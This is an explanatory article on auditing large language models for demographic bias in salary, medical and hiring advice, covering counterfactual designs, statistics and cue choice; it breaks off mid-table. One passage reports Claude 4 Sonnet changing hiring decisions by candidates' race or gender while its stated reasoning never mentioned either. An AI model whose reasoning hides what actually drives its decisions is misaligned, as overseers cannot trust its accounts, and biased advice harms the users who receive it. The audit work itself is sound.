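# Bias auditing of large language models in high-stakes advice: methods, metrics and their limits

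## What a bias audit of AI advice is

A bias audit is a planned test of whether a system treats people differently by race, gender or other group membership when it should not. People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice on pay, illness, money and the law. Researchers audit that advice much as social scientists have long audited employers. They send a model two requests that differ only in the signs of who is asking, and compare the answers.

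Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models what salary a job candidate should aim for, 20,000 times each. They kept the candidate's qualifications and experience the same and changed the first name and pronouns. All four models recommended more for men, with average gaps ranging from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A woman who received one of these answers would have had little reason to suspect a gap, because finding it requires sending the same request for a man with her résumé and comparing the answers.

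A counterfactual pair is two requests that are identical except for the cue, meaning whatever indicates which group a person belongs to. For example, a marketing manager named Emily and one named Greg, each with ten years' experience, ask what salary to request. The cue here is the name, but it can also be a stated label ("I am a woman"), a dialect or an earlier conversation. Many audits put the request inside a vignette, a short written case, such as one about a 45-year-old who has had chest pain since breakfast and wonders whether to go to hospital.

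### How many people ask for such advice

Health is the best-documented use. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use differed by group: 56% of Asian adults (English speakers only), 39% of Hispanic adults, 35% of Black adults and 29% of White adults. Any bias in health advice would therefore reach some groups more often than others. The totals depend on how the question is worded. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* put the share who use chatbots for "medical advice" at 20%. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 29% used AI for health information or advice at least monthly,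 up from about 17% two years earlier.

The best figure on chatbot use for legal problems comes from a survey of 3,287 people across the UK, described in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had taken it to a chatbot. Their problems included housing, employment, debt and family law.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for financial advice differ widely. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey quotes the economist Taha Choukhmane as saying that half of Americans do, but Choukhmane names no survey. In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports a Gallup study in which 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI. About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the safer estimate is roughly 13 or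 14% of all adults.

Career advice has no comparable population survey. The closest is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which classified about 639,000 conversations and found that in about 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% concerned health, 26% careers and 11% personal finance. The figures describe the users of one product, who are not a representative sample of the public.

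### Where the method comes from

The method is much older than language models. By 1970, researchers in Britain were testing employers with written applications from fictitious candidates, a design that economists call a correspondence experiment. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés a distinctively white name and the other half a distinctively African-American one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not read them as African-American names, although the birth records marked them as such.

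Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with African-American names, a ratio of 1.50. Because the names were assigned at random, they had to be the cause of the difference. Researchers who compare real workers cannot draw that conclusion, because employers may have seen something that is missing from the data. Earlier studies sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two people match exactly, and the actors knew what the study was about.

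This design works better on a language model than on an employer. An employer who receives the same résumé under two names may notice the duplicate, but a model that receives each version in a fresh conversation has no record of the other. Repeating the test on a model also takes little time or money.

### Advice to the user and judgements about someone else

Most correspondence experiments concern decisions about other people, and the first audits of language models often did too. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district, changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and had eight models rate each candidate from 1 to 5. The models, from the now long superseded GPT-4 generation, rated female candidates moderately higher than male ones and generally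 rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones.

That is the opposite of the salary test, where men did better. The two tests used different models and different tasks, and Gaebler and colleagues conclude that each application needs its own audit.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether a user's name changes a chatbot's answers. Their paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, uses "third-person fairness" for fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, and "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user in the conversation. The same topic can involve either kind. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) put a salary question to several ChatGPT models, sometimes as the new employee and sometimes as the employer. GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 between the two versions. The new employee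 is the user in one version and the person under discussion in the other, so an audit that tests only one provides little evidence about the other.

Advice is also harder to audit than a decision. Auditors can count decisions such as callbacks or loans, but advice is mostly prose, and its bias may lie in what it emphasises. In an earlier study, Born and colleagues used free-form questions and got 6,000 answers containing 139,151 mentions of things to negotiate, which they had to sort into categories before they could compare the answers. Advice to women accounted for 80% of the mentions of childcare support, and advice to men accounted for 89% of the mentions of client engagement. An auditor who recorded only the salary figure would have missed these differences.

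Often there is also no right answer to check the advice against. In the study that Vereckey describes, Choukhmane and his co-authors asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for financial advice, then simulated a lifetime of following the answers. The simulated women had about $50,000 less than the men at age 60. Around two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what women and men wrote. The remaining third came from labelling the same request as a woman's instead of a man's. A counterfactual pair measures only that third, and it can't show whether the changed advice is a mistake. Choukhmane notes that women and men differ in life expectancy and income risk, and that there is no accepted standard for how much advice should vary as a result.

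People may also ignore the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. These figures are probably too high, since 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also reported following advice. People do seem to distinguish between good and bad reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. An audit of the advice alone therefore cannot show how much of a $15,915 gap in recommended salary would become a gap in pay.

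### Random variation and the size of a gap

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This draw is called sampling, and it is the main reason why the same request can bring back $120,000 on one run and $130,000 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*<sub>i</sub>, then at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

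*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*).

Suppose, treating each figure as a single token, that at *T* = 1 a model answers $120,000 with probability 0.6 and $130,000 with probability 0.4, whoever asks. At *T* = 0.5 the split becomes about 69 to 31, at *T* = 2 about 55 to 45, and as *T* approaches zero the likelier figure wins every time. (In practice small numerical differences in the hardware can change an answer even then.)

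This imaginary model has no bias, but at *T* = 1 one request from Emily and one from Greg will get different figures 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and Greg will get the higher figure in half of those cases. A screenshot of two unequal answers is therefore very weak evidence of bias. As Eloundou and colleagues point out, an audit has to compare whole distributions of answers, and a difference between groups matters only if it exceeds the instability floor, the share of repeat runs in which the answer changes although the request has not.

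An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how certain we can be that it exists. A salary gap can be stated in dollars, but to compare measures with different units, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If salary recommendations for men and women differ by $5,000 on average and the standard deviation is $10,000, *d* is 0.5. Born and colleagues found values from 0.14 to 0.56 across their four models. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average recommendation for a man exceeds about 56% of the recommendations for women when *d* is 0.14, and about 71% when it is 0.56. All four gaps were statistically significant, but even small gaps can reach significance with 20,000 queries per model, so effect sizes are more useful for comparing the models.

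A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The margin of error in an opinion poll is half the width of such an interval. Fortune (2026), for example, gives plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for a poll of 5,075 US adults. In the free-form salary study, the gap was $2,408 with a standard error of $159, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from $2,097 to $2,720. Smaller samples give wider intervals. Among the women's résumés that Bertrand and Mullainathan sent for sales jobs, about 500 per group, the callback rate was 1.54 percentage points higher for white names, but an interval calculated from their counts runs from about −1.7 to 4.8. That result is compatible with no discrimination and also with a larger gap than the study found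 overall.

A narrow interval can also mislead. Born and colleagues pooled their four models and estimated a gap of $5,820, with an interval of $5,547 to $6,092, but the gaps for individual models ranged from under $2,000 to almost $16,000. They advise readers to look at the individual models instead.

Whether these numbers can be trusted depends on two further properties of the measure. One is reliability, the extent to which the measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg and, a minute later, 74 kg is unreliable. Gaebler and colleagues tested reliability by having GPT-4 translate their instructions into another language and back, which changed "teacher" to "educator" and "fit" to "suitability". Across four such rewordings, the gaps moved only slightly more than chance would explain.

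Validity is how far a measure captures what it is said to measure. A scale that always reads 4 kg too heavy is reliable but wrong. Audits can have the same problem. If a hiring model deleted the applicant's name before rating the résumé, a test that swaps names would find no gap however often it was run, even if the model penalised people for a race it had inferred from the rest of the file. Gaebler and colleagues found that models can accurately infer race and gender from such redacted files.

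### The steps of an audit

An audit involves nine steps, and an error in an early one usually cannot be repaired later.

1. Choose the cases, and decide in advance which differences would count as bias. The free-form salary study used three occupations and two ages, 35 and 45.
2. Choose the cue. A first name is closer to ordinary use than "I am a woman", but it may also suggest age or social class.
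3. Choose the answer format: a number, yes or no, a rating, a ranking or free prose.
4. Make the measure reliable, with several questions and wordings, so that the result does not hang on one sentence.
5. Score the answers. This takes no effort for a salary and a great deal for a page of advice.
6. Test whether the gap between groups exceeds the model's own inconsistency.
7. Apply a fairness metric where one fits. The impact ratio, for instance, divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by that of the most favoured group; for the callbacks in Boston and Chicago it is 6.45 / 9.65, or 0.67.
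8. Check the result against real use, in which people write their own questions and reveal their identity in their own ways.
9. Report the findings together with the configuration, meaning the exact model version, settings, instructions and software. Companies update their models often, and a result belongs to the version that produced it.

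## Choosing the cases and deciding which differences count as bias

Before comparing answers, an auditor has to decide where group membership should make no difference. This is fairly easy for a salary question. Suppose Emily and Greg give the same job title, city, employer, degree, ten years' experience and latest performance review. An employer can legitimately base pay on these details, and once the request states them, a person's sex gives no further reason to ask for more or less. The model is therefore biased if it recommends that Greg ask for $5,000 more on average.

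In medical cases, however, good advice can depend on the patient's sex or age. If a 30-year-old woman writes that a sharp pain started low in her abdomen this morning, she may have an ectopic pregnancy, one growing outside the womb, which can kill her, so good advice includes a pregnancy test. The same advice would be useless to nearly all men. Age matters too, since chest pain is far more likely to mean a heart attack at 75 than at 25. An audit that counted every difference as bias would penalize a model for giving good medical advice.

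In both examples, the label should matter only if it indicates a relevant fact that the case leaves out. Sex indicates no such fact in the salary request, but in the medical one it bears on whether the writer could be pregnant. An auditor can either accept different advice there or add the missing fact. Adding "a pregnancy test was negative" removes one reason for different advice but not all of them, because a negative test doesn't rule out a twisted ovary.

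### Writing down the defensible differences first

Careful auditors decide which differences count as bias before they see the model's answers, because afterwards they could find an excuse for almost any gap. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, interviewed Stanford clinicians in ten specialties and then wrote 38 prompts, most of them in pairs with and without an LGBTQIA+ identity. They sorted the prompts by whether identity should not, could or should affect care, and gave a reason each time. Lesbian women need Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, under the same guidelines as other women, so different advice would be an error. A trans man's kidney test might need a different reading if he takes testosterone, though the evidence is unclear. The answer should change if a patient who reports low mood, weight gain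 and low libido is asexual, because low libido may be normal for them.

Reviewers judged 43 to 62% of answers inappropriate, depending on the model, when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47 to 65% when it did not. Counting inappropriate answers alone would therefore have shown no disadvantage, but the reviewers found more severe bias in the answers to prompts that mentioned an identity.

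Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, prepared a register for auditing AI systems that make a series of clinical decisions. Where a patient's attribute might be medically relevant to a decision, the register records which direction of difference a clinician could defend. They finalized the register in a public, dated code repository on 27 June 2026, two months before their first runs.

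They also want a range of acceptable actions for each case, since two doctors may treat the same pain differently without either being wrong. Those ranges have not yet had a full medical review; one geriatrician has looked at four drafts, two of them outside her specialty. Even a full review would leave a problem that Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. The ranges come from published rules, which come from the same care system whose disparities prompted the audit, so a model that gave every patient too little pain relief could pass.

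### Equal treatment or tailored advice

People disagree about which differences count as bias. The best argument for equal treatment is that a group label describes an average, while the user is one person who can state whatever is relevant. If a model recommends lower salaries to women because women earn less, each woman who follows the advice helps preserve the pay gap. Similarly, US law generally forbids employers and lenders to treat people differently because of race or sex, even where the average difference is real.

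The best argument for tailoring advice is that identical advice can be worse for some people. *What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) gives the example of investment, where someone with little money may do better with bonds than with volatile shares, and wealth differs by race and gender. The same argument applies to salary advice, because if employers penalise women who ask for a lot, a woman is better off knowing it.

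In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have mostly ignored cases where a model should distinguish between groups. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and classed 32 as rewarding models that ignore group membership. In half of their own 16,000 questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats both alike. They measure difference awareness as the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group. A model that picks correctly in 600 of 1,000 such questions scores 0.6, while guessing among the three possible answers scores about 0.33. A companion measure tests whether the model distinguishes between groups only where it should.

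Some of these questions have factual answers. Under US law, a clothing shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee's baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. Others, such as whether a white American should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party, depend on a value. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject some of the values and generally advise against averaging scores across topics. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses only the value-based questions, because a wrong answer to a factual one may just mean that the model lacks the fact.

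Auditors can narrow the dispute by judging each part of an answer separately. A model can recommend $130,000 to both Emily and Greg and also warn Emily that some employers react badly when women negotiate. An audit can require the figures to match but allow the warnings to differ, as long as the auditor specifies this in advance.

### Emergency cases under 31 identity labels

The best-known medical audit is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half from real patients and half synthetic, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. Each model received every case once without a label and again with each of 31 labels for characteristics such as race, gender, sexuality, income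 or housing, while the symptoms stayed the same. The team asked each model to assess how urgent the case was, what further tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to order a mental health assessment. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, and all nine changed their recommendations depending on the label.

The most striking result was that some LGBTQIA+ labels led to recommendations for a mental health assessment about six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people on average, which could justify asking about mood somewhat more often, but not a sixfold increase in recommended assessments among patients with identical symptoms. Accounts differ about the comparison behind the figure. TechTarget gives clinical need, Chang and colleagues give a doctors' baseline or the unlabelled case, and *AI health literacy as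 a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) gives other groups. A comparison with other groups would show only that the advice differs, while a comparison with doctors' judgement would also suggest that it is wrong.

A later test makes the differences even harder to defend on clinical grounds. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 of the cases, and the model recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73% of cases for comparable groups. A recommendation made in every case cannot depend on the symptoms. A hospital could defend screening all its patients, but it would struggle to defend singling out those with certain labels whatever their complaint.

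In the nine-model audit, patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were also more likely to receive recommendations for urgent care. Homelessness may justify some of this difference, since a patient with nowhere to rest or keep medicine may need a hospital bed when someone else could go home, but being Black or LGBTQIA+ provides no comparable reason. It is also unclear whether extra urgency harms the patient, because it takes time and money but may catch an emergency. The same groups received more recommendations for invasive procedures, which are harder to defend because the procedures carry risks and should be chosen based on symptoms and test results, which did not change.

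The models recommended advanced imaging such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. This is the clearest unjustified difference in the study, because cost may affect whether a patient accepts a scan but not whether the patient medically needs one. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

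Other cases can reverse the pattern. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 synthetic dizziness cases, using 33 sociodemographic labels. Mental health referrals fell by 12.2 percentage points for Black transgender women and by 7.7 points for homeless patients, compared with the unlabelled case. Recommendations for brain imaging rose by 4.0 points for low-income patients. The two audits also used different models, so the change in medical complaint may not fully explain the reversal. Still, the emergency audit does not establish that models generally over-refer marginalised patients to mental health services.

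### How much detail a case should hold

The gaps in the dizziness study shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Haim and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of detail directly, using the late-2023 version of GPT-4. They wrote 42 prompt templates covering 14 situations, such as buying a used car or making a job offer, each at three levels of detail. The least detailed version gave little beyond a name. The second added a description, such as a bicycle's make and model, and the third also added a numerical anchor, such as the bicycle's estimated value. They filled each template with 40 names that people strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers.

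| Average answer | Names compared | Name only | With description | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offer for a bicycle | Black / white | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Opening offer for a house | Black / white | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |
| Salary offer to a lawyer | women / men | $79,580 / $83,218 | $65,665 / $70,900 | $129,595 / $128,990 |
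| Chance of winning a city council seat | Black / white | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 45% / 52% |

The name in the bicycle question belongs to the seller, so a low offer benefits the user and hurts the person named. Given only the seller's name, GPT-4 suggested offering Black sellers less than half as much as white sellers. The anchor removed that gap and removed or nearly removed most of the others.

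Adding descriptions was less dependable. For the lawyer, adding age and experience widened the gap between men and women from $3,638 to $5,235. For the house, adding a description produced a racial gap of nearly $27,000. Some of GPT-4's answers explicitly assumed that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. The prompt named the city but not the neighbourhood, so the model inferred this relevant fact from the seller's race.

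Anchors do not always work. In the council race, adding that the candidate had raised $300,000 opened a gap of seven points, perhaps because a sum raised, unlike a bicycle's value, does not point to a particular answer. When an anchor does work, it may determine the answer by itself. GPT-4 ranked every athlete 45th, under every name and in all four sports, when told that similar athletes had ranked between 40th and 50th. That result shows only that the model can pick the middle of a range. Anchors can also carry bias of their own. The lawyer's anchor was her previous salary, and if an earlier employer underpaid her, a model that follows the anchor will pass on the underpayment.

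More detail can also create a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with a simple hiring test in which models had seemed fair. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers to signal race and gender, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple test, four open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

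All the gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, which had seemed an obvious cause. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but a further instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

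These results fit with those of Haim and colleagues if we distinguish two kinds of detail. Some details, such as a bicycle's value or a clear set of symptoms, bear directly on the answer and leave less room for a stereotype. Others, such as a company's culture, make the request more realistic but give no information about the candidate. An audit of salary or medical advice therefore needs cases at several levels of detail, because users vary in how much they tell a chatbot. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers a systematic way to produce them. Physicians mark the details that decide each medical question, about twelve on average, and software makes further versions that each omit one. The auditor can then see which omissions make the model's response depend on the patient's pronouns. The paper's own test measured only how similar GPT-4.1's explanations were across pronouns,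 and did not separate the pronoun's effect from the model's ordinary variation.

Cases also need to be difficult enough, because changing a candidate's name cannot change the result if the model would interview everyone or no one. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the 10% rule, so Karvonen and Marks used an older version for that rule. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote clear, intermediate and borderline cases for each type of decision. Borderline cases are the most likely to reveal bias, but a set of only borderline cases would exaggerate how often bias affects ordinary users.

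### Who writes the cases

Experts write the most accurate cases, but slowly, which is why Chang and colleagues had only 38 prompts. A language model can produce far more. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used a language model to list decisions that people might hand to an AI system, and then to write a template for each decision with blanks for age, race and gender. They read all 96 templates and kept 70, on subjects from mortgages to parole. Filling the blanks with nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each template, or 9,450 prompts.

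The discrimination score is the log odds of a "yes" for a given group minus the log odds for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 means that where he has a 50% chance of a "yes", the group has a 73% chance. Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial gaps were much smaller when a name signalled race than when the prompt stated it.

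The score is valid only if "yes" is good for the person concerned. Human raters gave the questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality, but *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the raters saw only 29 of the 70 scenarios. The paper excludes five scenarios as faulty. In two of those, "yes" means blocking a caller or suspending someone's account. If a model gave women the better outcome 10 percentage points more often in all 70 scenarios, those two would count in the wrong direction and the measured average would be 9.4 points. That error is small, but the same two scenarios would cause a larger one in a shorter list.

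It matters more whether the listed decisions should ignore group membership at all. Two of the scenarios ask whether to go on a date, and Wang and colleagues object that the method treats any preference about age or gender there as discrimination. Age raises the same problem in the scenarios about organ transplants and military enlistment, where candidates are aged 20 to 100.

Requests from real users are the most realistic, but people from different groups also write differently, so comparing their requests doesn't isolate the effect of the group label. Auditors can avoid this by taking real material and changing only the cue to the person's group, as Karvonen and Marks did with résumés. Someone still has to read each case, because an unchanged detail, such as a women's college, may contradict the new name or reveal the original person's group.

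### How many cases a general claim needs

Running the same case again makes the result for that case more precise, but it provides no information about other cases. Suppose an audit uses *K* cases and sends each version of each case *R* times. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true gap from case to case, and *w* is that of repeated answers to one request, the standard error of the average gap is

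√(*s*²/*K* + 2*w*²/(*KR*)).

More runs reduce the error from variation between repeated answers, but not the error from variation between cases. If the gap in a salary audit varies by $4,000 between occupations and repeated answers vary by $10,000, ten occupations with 1,000 runs of each version give a margin of error of about ±$2,500. Spreading the same total over 100 occupations, with 100 runs of each version, reduces the margin to about ±$830. Getting to ±$500 takes about 250 occupations, even with unlimited runs.

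Audits of yes-or-no advice can need more cases, because a test of whether changes lean in one direction uses only the cases where the answer changed. The rarer these changes are, the more cases an audit needs. Bellibatlu and colleagues planned for 25 cases with changed answers, a number they call illustrative. From a trial on four cases, they calculated that an audit would need 184 cases in total. After a trial on sixteen, the estimate rose to 289, and estimates for individual decisions ranged from 140 to 1,125.

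Small audits are better at finding large problems than at ruling out modest ones. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which used 60 clinician-written vignettes, found no significant effect of race or sex, but its confidence intervals did not exclude differences large enough to matter clinically.

These calculations also assume that the cases are a random sample of the field, and in most audits they are not. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose their sixteen cases by design and say their results hold only for those cases. Tessler and colleagues collected 2,040,000 answers, all about dizziness. To support a claim about medical advice in general, an auditor would first have to define the field, for instance as all the health questions one chatbot received in a month, and then draw a few hundred at random. Separate claims about heart disease or pregnancy would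 each need a sample of similar size.

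## Telling the model who is asking

After preparing the cases, the auditor has to give the model some sign of the user's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four common cues. In one of its health questions, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor.

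A stated label adds a line to the model's notes about the user, such as "User is a Black male". This method isolates group membership best, because the question stays the same and the model can hardly miss the label. But few users introduce themselves this way, and the label may have effects of its own. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may treat a label as a request for tailored advice. Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that a label may instead mask bias in models trained to be careful about race.

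A first name, such as Tyrone, also leaves the question unchanged, but it suggests age and social class as well as race and gender. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to prefer older and more popular names, and both age and popularity mattered more than race. An auditor who compares a rare, recent Black name with a common, old-fashioned white one could therefore mistake an age effect for a racial one. Class is harder to control for. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that their names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but that impressions of social status varied with race. They treat any gap in the results as a response to everything the name suggests.

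Writing the user's question in African American Vernacular English, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss", tests whether a way of writing affects the advice, but it also changes the question's formality and lowers its reading level by about two-thirds of a school grade. Many Black Americans do not write this way, and some other people do. There is also no equivalent white dialect that does not suggest a region or class, so Tonneau and colleagues used standard English for the comparison.

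The fourth cue is an earlier conversation, such as one about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. Real users often have such a history, but it contains much more than clues to their identity. The conversations in this study lengthened the average request from 42 words to between 182 and 288, made its tone more positive and introduced new topics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that topic explained most of the differences in advice after such conversations, and that models could rarely work out the user's group. If the women in a sample had talked about illness more often than the men, a gap in health advice might reflect only that difference in topic.

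### Whether the cues agree

Tonneau and colleagues started with 501 questions about health, salaries and employment law, and varied the wording, jobs and cities to make 14,440. They then added cues to the user's race (Black or white) and gender (male or female), which gave 14.8 million prompts. The cues included names from three published lists and conversations from two collections of real chats. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered the prompts with a yes, a no or a salary.

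| Cue | Example | What else it conveys | Requests with a Black cue that GPT-5.2 attributed to a Black user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "User is a Black male" | possible request for tailored advice | 99.3% |
| First name | Tyrone | age, class, popularity | 8.6–35.6%, depending on the list |
| Dialect | "I done had…" | reading level, formality, region | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | converting a Cadillac | topic, length, tone | about 0.2% |

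Tonneau and colleagues tested whether two cues for the same group have the same effect. For each request, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the average answer with one, then correlated these differences across requests. The correlation was about 0.99 between name lists and 0.92 between the two sets of conversations. It was lower between different types of cue, at 0.84 between names and labels, about 0.7 between conversations and the other types, and 0.49 between dialect and the others.

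The highest of these figures probably exaggerate the agreement. Each request had about 100 Black names from each list but only one version without a cue, which each open model answered three times and GPT-5.2 once. That uncued answer is noisy, and the calculation subtracts the same noise from every cue. A hypothetical model that answered yes 70% of the time regardless of name would show a shift of about +0.7 for every name list if its one uncued answer was no, and about −0.3 if it was yes. The lists would correlate at nearly 1 even though the names had no effect. Dialect also has only one version per request, and for this model it would correlate with names at about 0.71. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.49, so dialect seems to work differently from the other cues.

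The average answers show the effect of the cue more directly. In a test of GPT-5.2 repeated five times, the share of health questions it answered yes to ranged from 72% to 92% across seven cue sets and the uncued version, and average recommended salaries ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. Each of these averages varied much less between runs, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points for the health answers and $676 for the salaries.

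The gaps between groups were smaller, and their direction often depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine pairings of a task and a model. In eight, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender gaps reversed in the same way, also in eight of the nine. Depending on the cue, Llama 3.1's salary advice ranged from 2.4% lower for women to 0.7% higher, or from $2,160 less to $630 more on a $90,000 salary.

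An auditor who relied on one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Some of these disagreements are mild, because one of the three possible verdicts is "no difference". All the racial gaps were also within about 8% of parity. These results make small gaps found with one cue unreliable, but they don't mean that a large gap is false.

### What the model infers

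The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the models classified the writer of each request as Black, white or unknown. Llama 3.1 identified between 5% and 11% of users with Black names as Black. OLMo2 identified none, from either names or dialect. When an audit that uses names finds no gap, the model may not have inferred anyone's race.

Recognition depends on the choice of names. GPT-5.2 did best with a list that includes Tyquan and Lakendra, and worst with one that includes Jackson, Monique and Vernon. Morla and colleagues got much clearer recognition, but they also used surnames.

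A cue can also change the answer when the model does not infer the user's group from it. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the request was in dialect. Users who write in dialect would still get worse advice, but the cause may be their writing style, so an auditor could not conclude from this evidence that the model was responding to race.

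### High correlations with different gaps

Weeber and colleagues tested six versions of these cues on seven models, all since superseded, with 1,666 questions. They correlated the models' answers under different cues, not the shifts each cue caused, and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. This need not contradict Tonneau and colleagues, because a model will tell a surgeon to ask for a higher salary than a cashier whatever the cue, and this alone produces a high correlation. If a stated label lowered every recommended salary by $5,000 and a name lowered none, the two sets of answers would still correlate perfectly.

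The cues did give different results when Weeber and colleagues looked for gaps between groups in 24 combinations, each pairing a task with age, gender or race. A name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, produced a significant gap in only one combination. A label in the user's message produced gaps in 20, and real earlier conversations produced them in nine. Another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine. They conclude that explicit labels may exaggerate how much advice varies in ordinary use.

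### Whose identity to vary

Unlike a salary question, a question about a relationship concerns at least two people. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang et al., 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits behaving badly and asks for advice. In one, the user runs an urban apiary with a partner and has spent the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

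Across ten models, answers blamed male users entirely about 23 percentage points more often than female users. Si and colleagues read this as harshness towards men. But the two versions differ in the partner's gender too, so the models may instead be protecting women from mistreatment. More versions would separate the explanations, as these invented rates of full blame show:

| User and partner | If models are harsher on men | If models protect women |
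|---|---|---|
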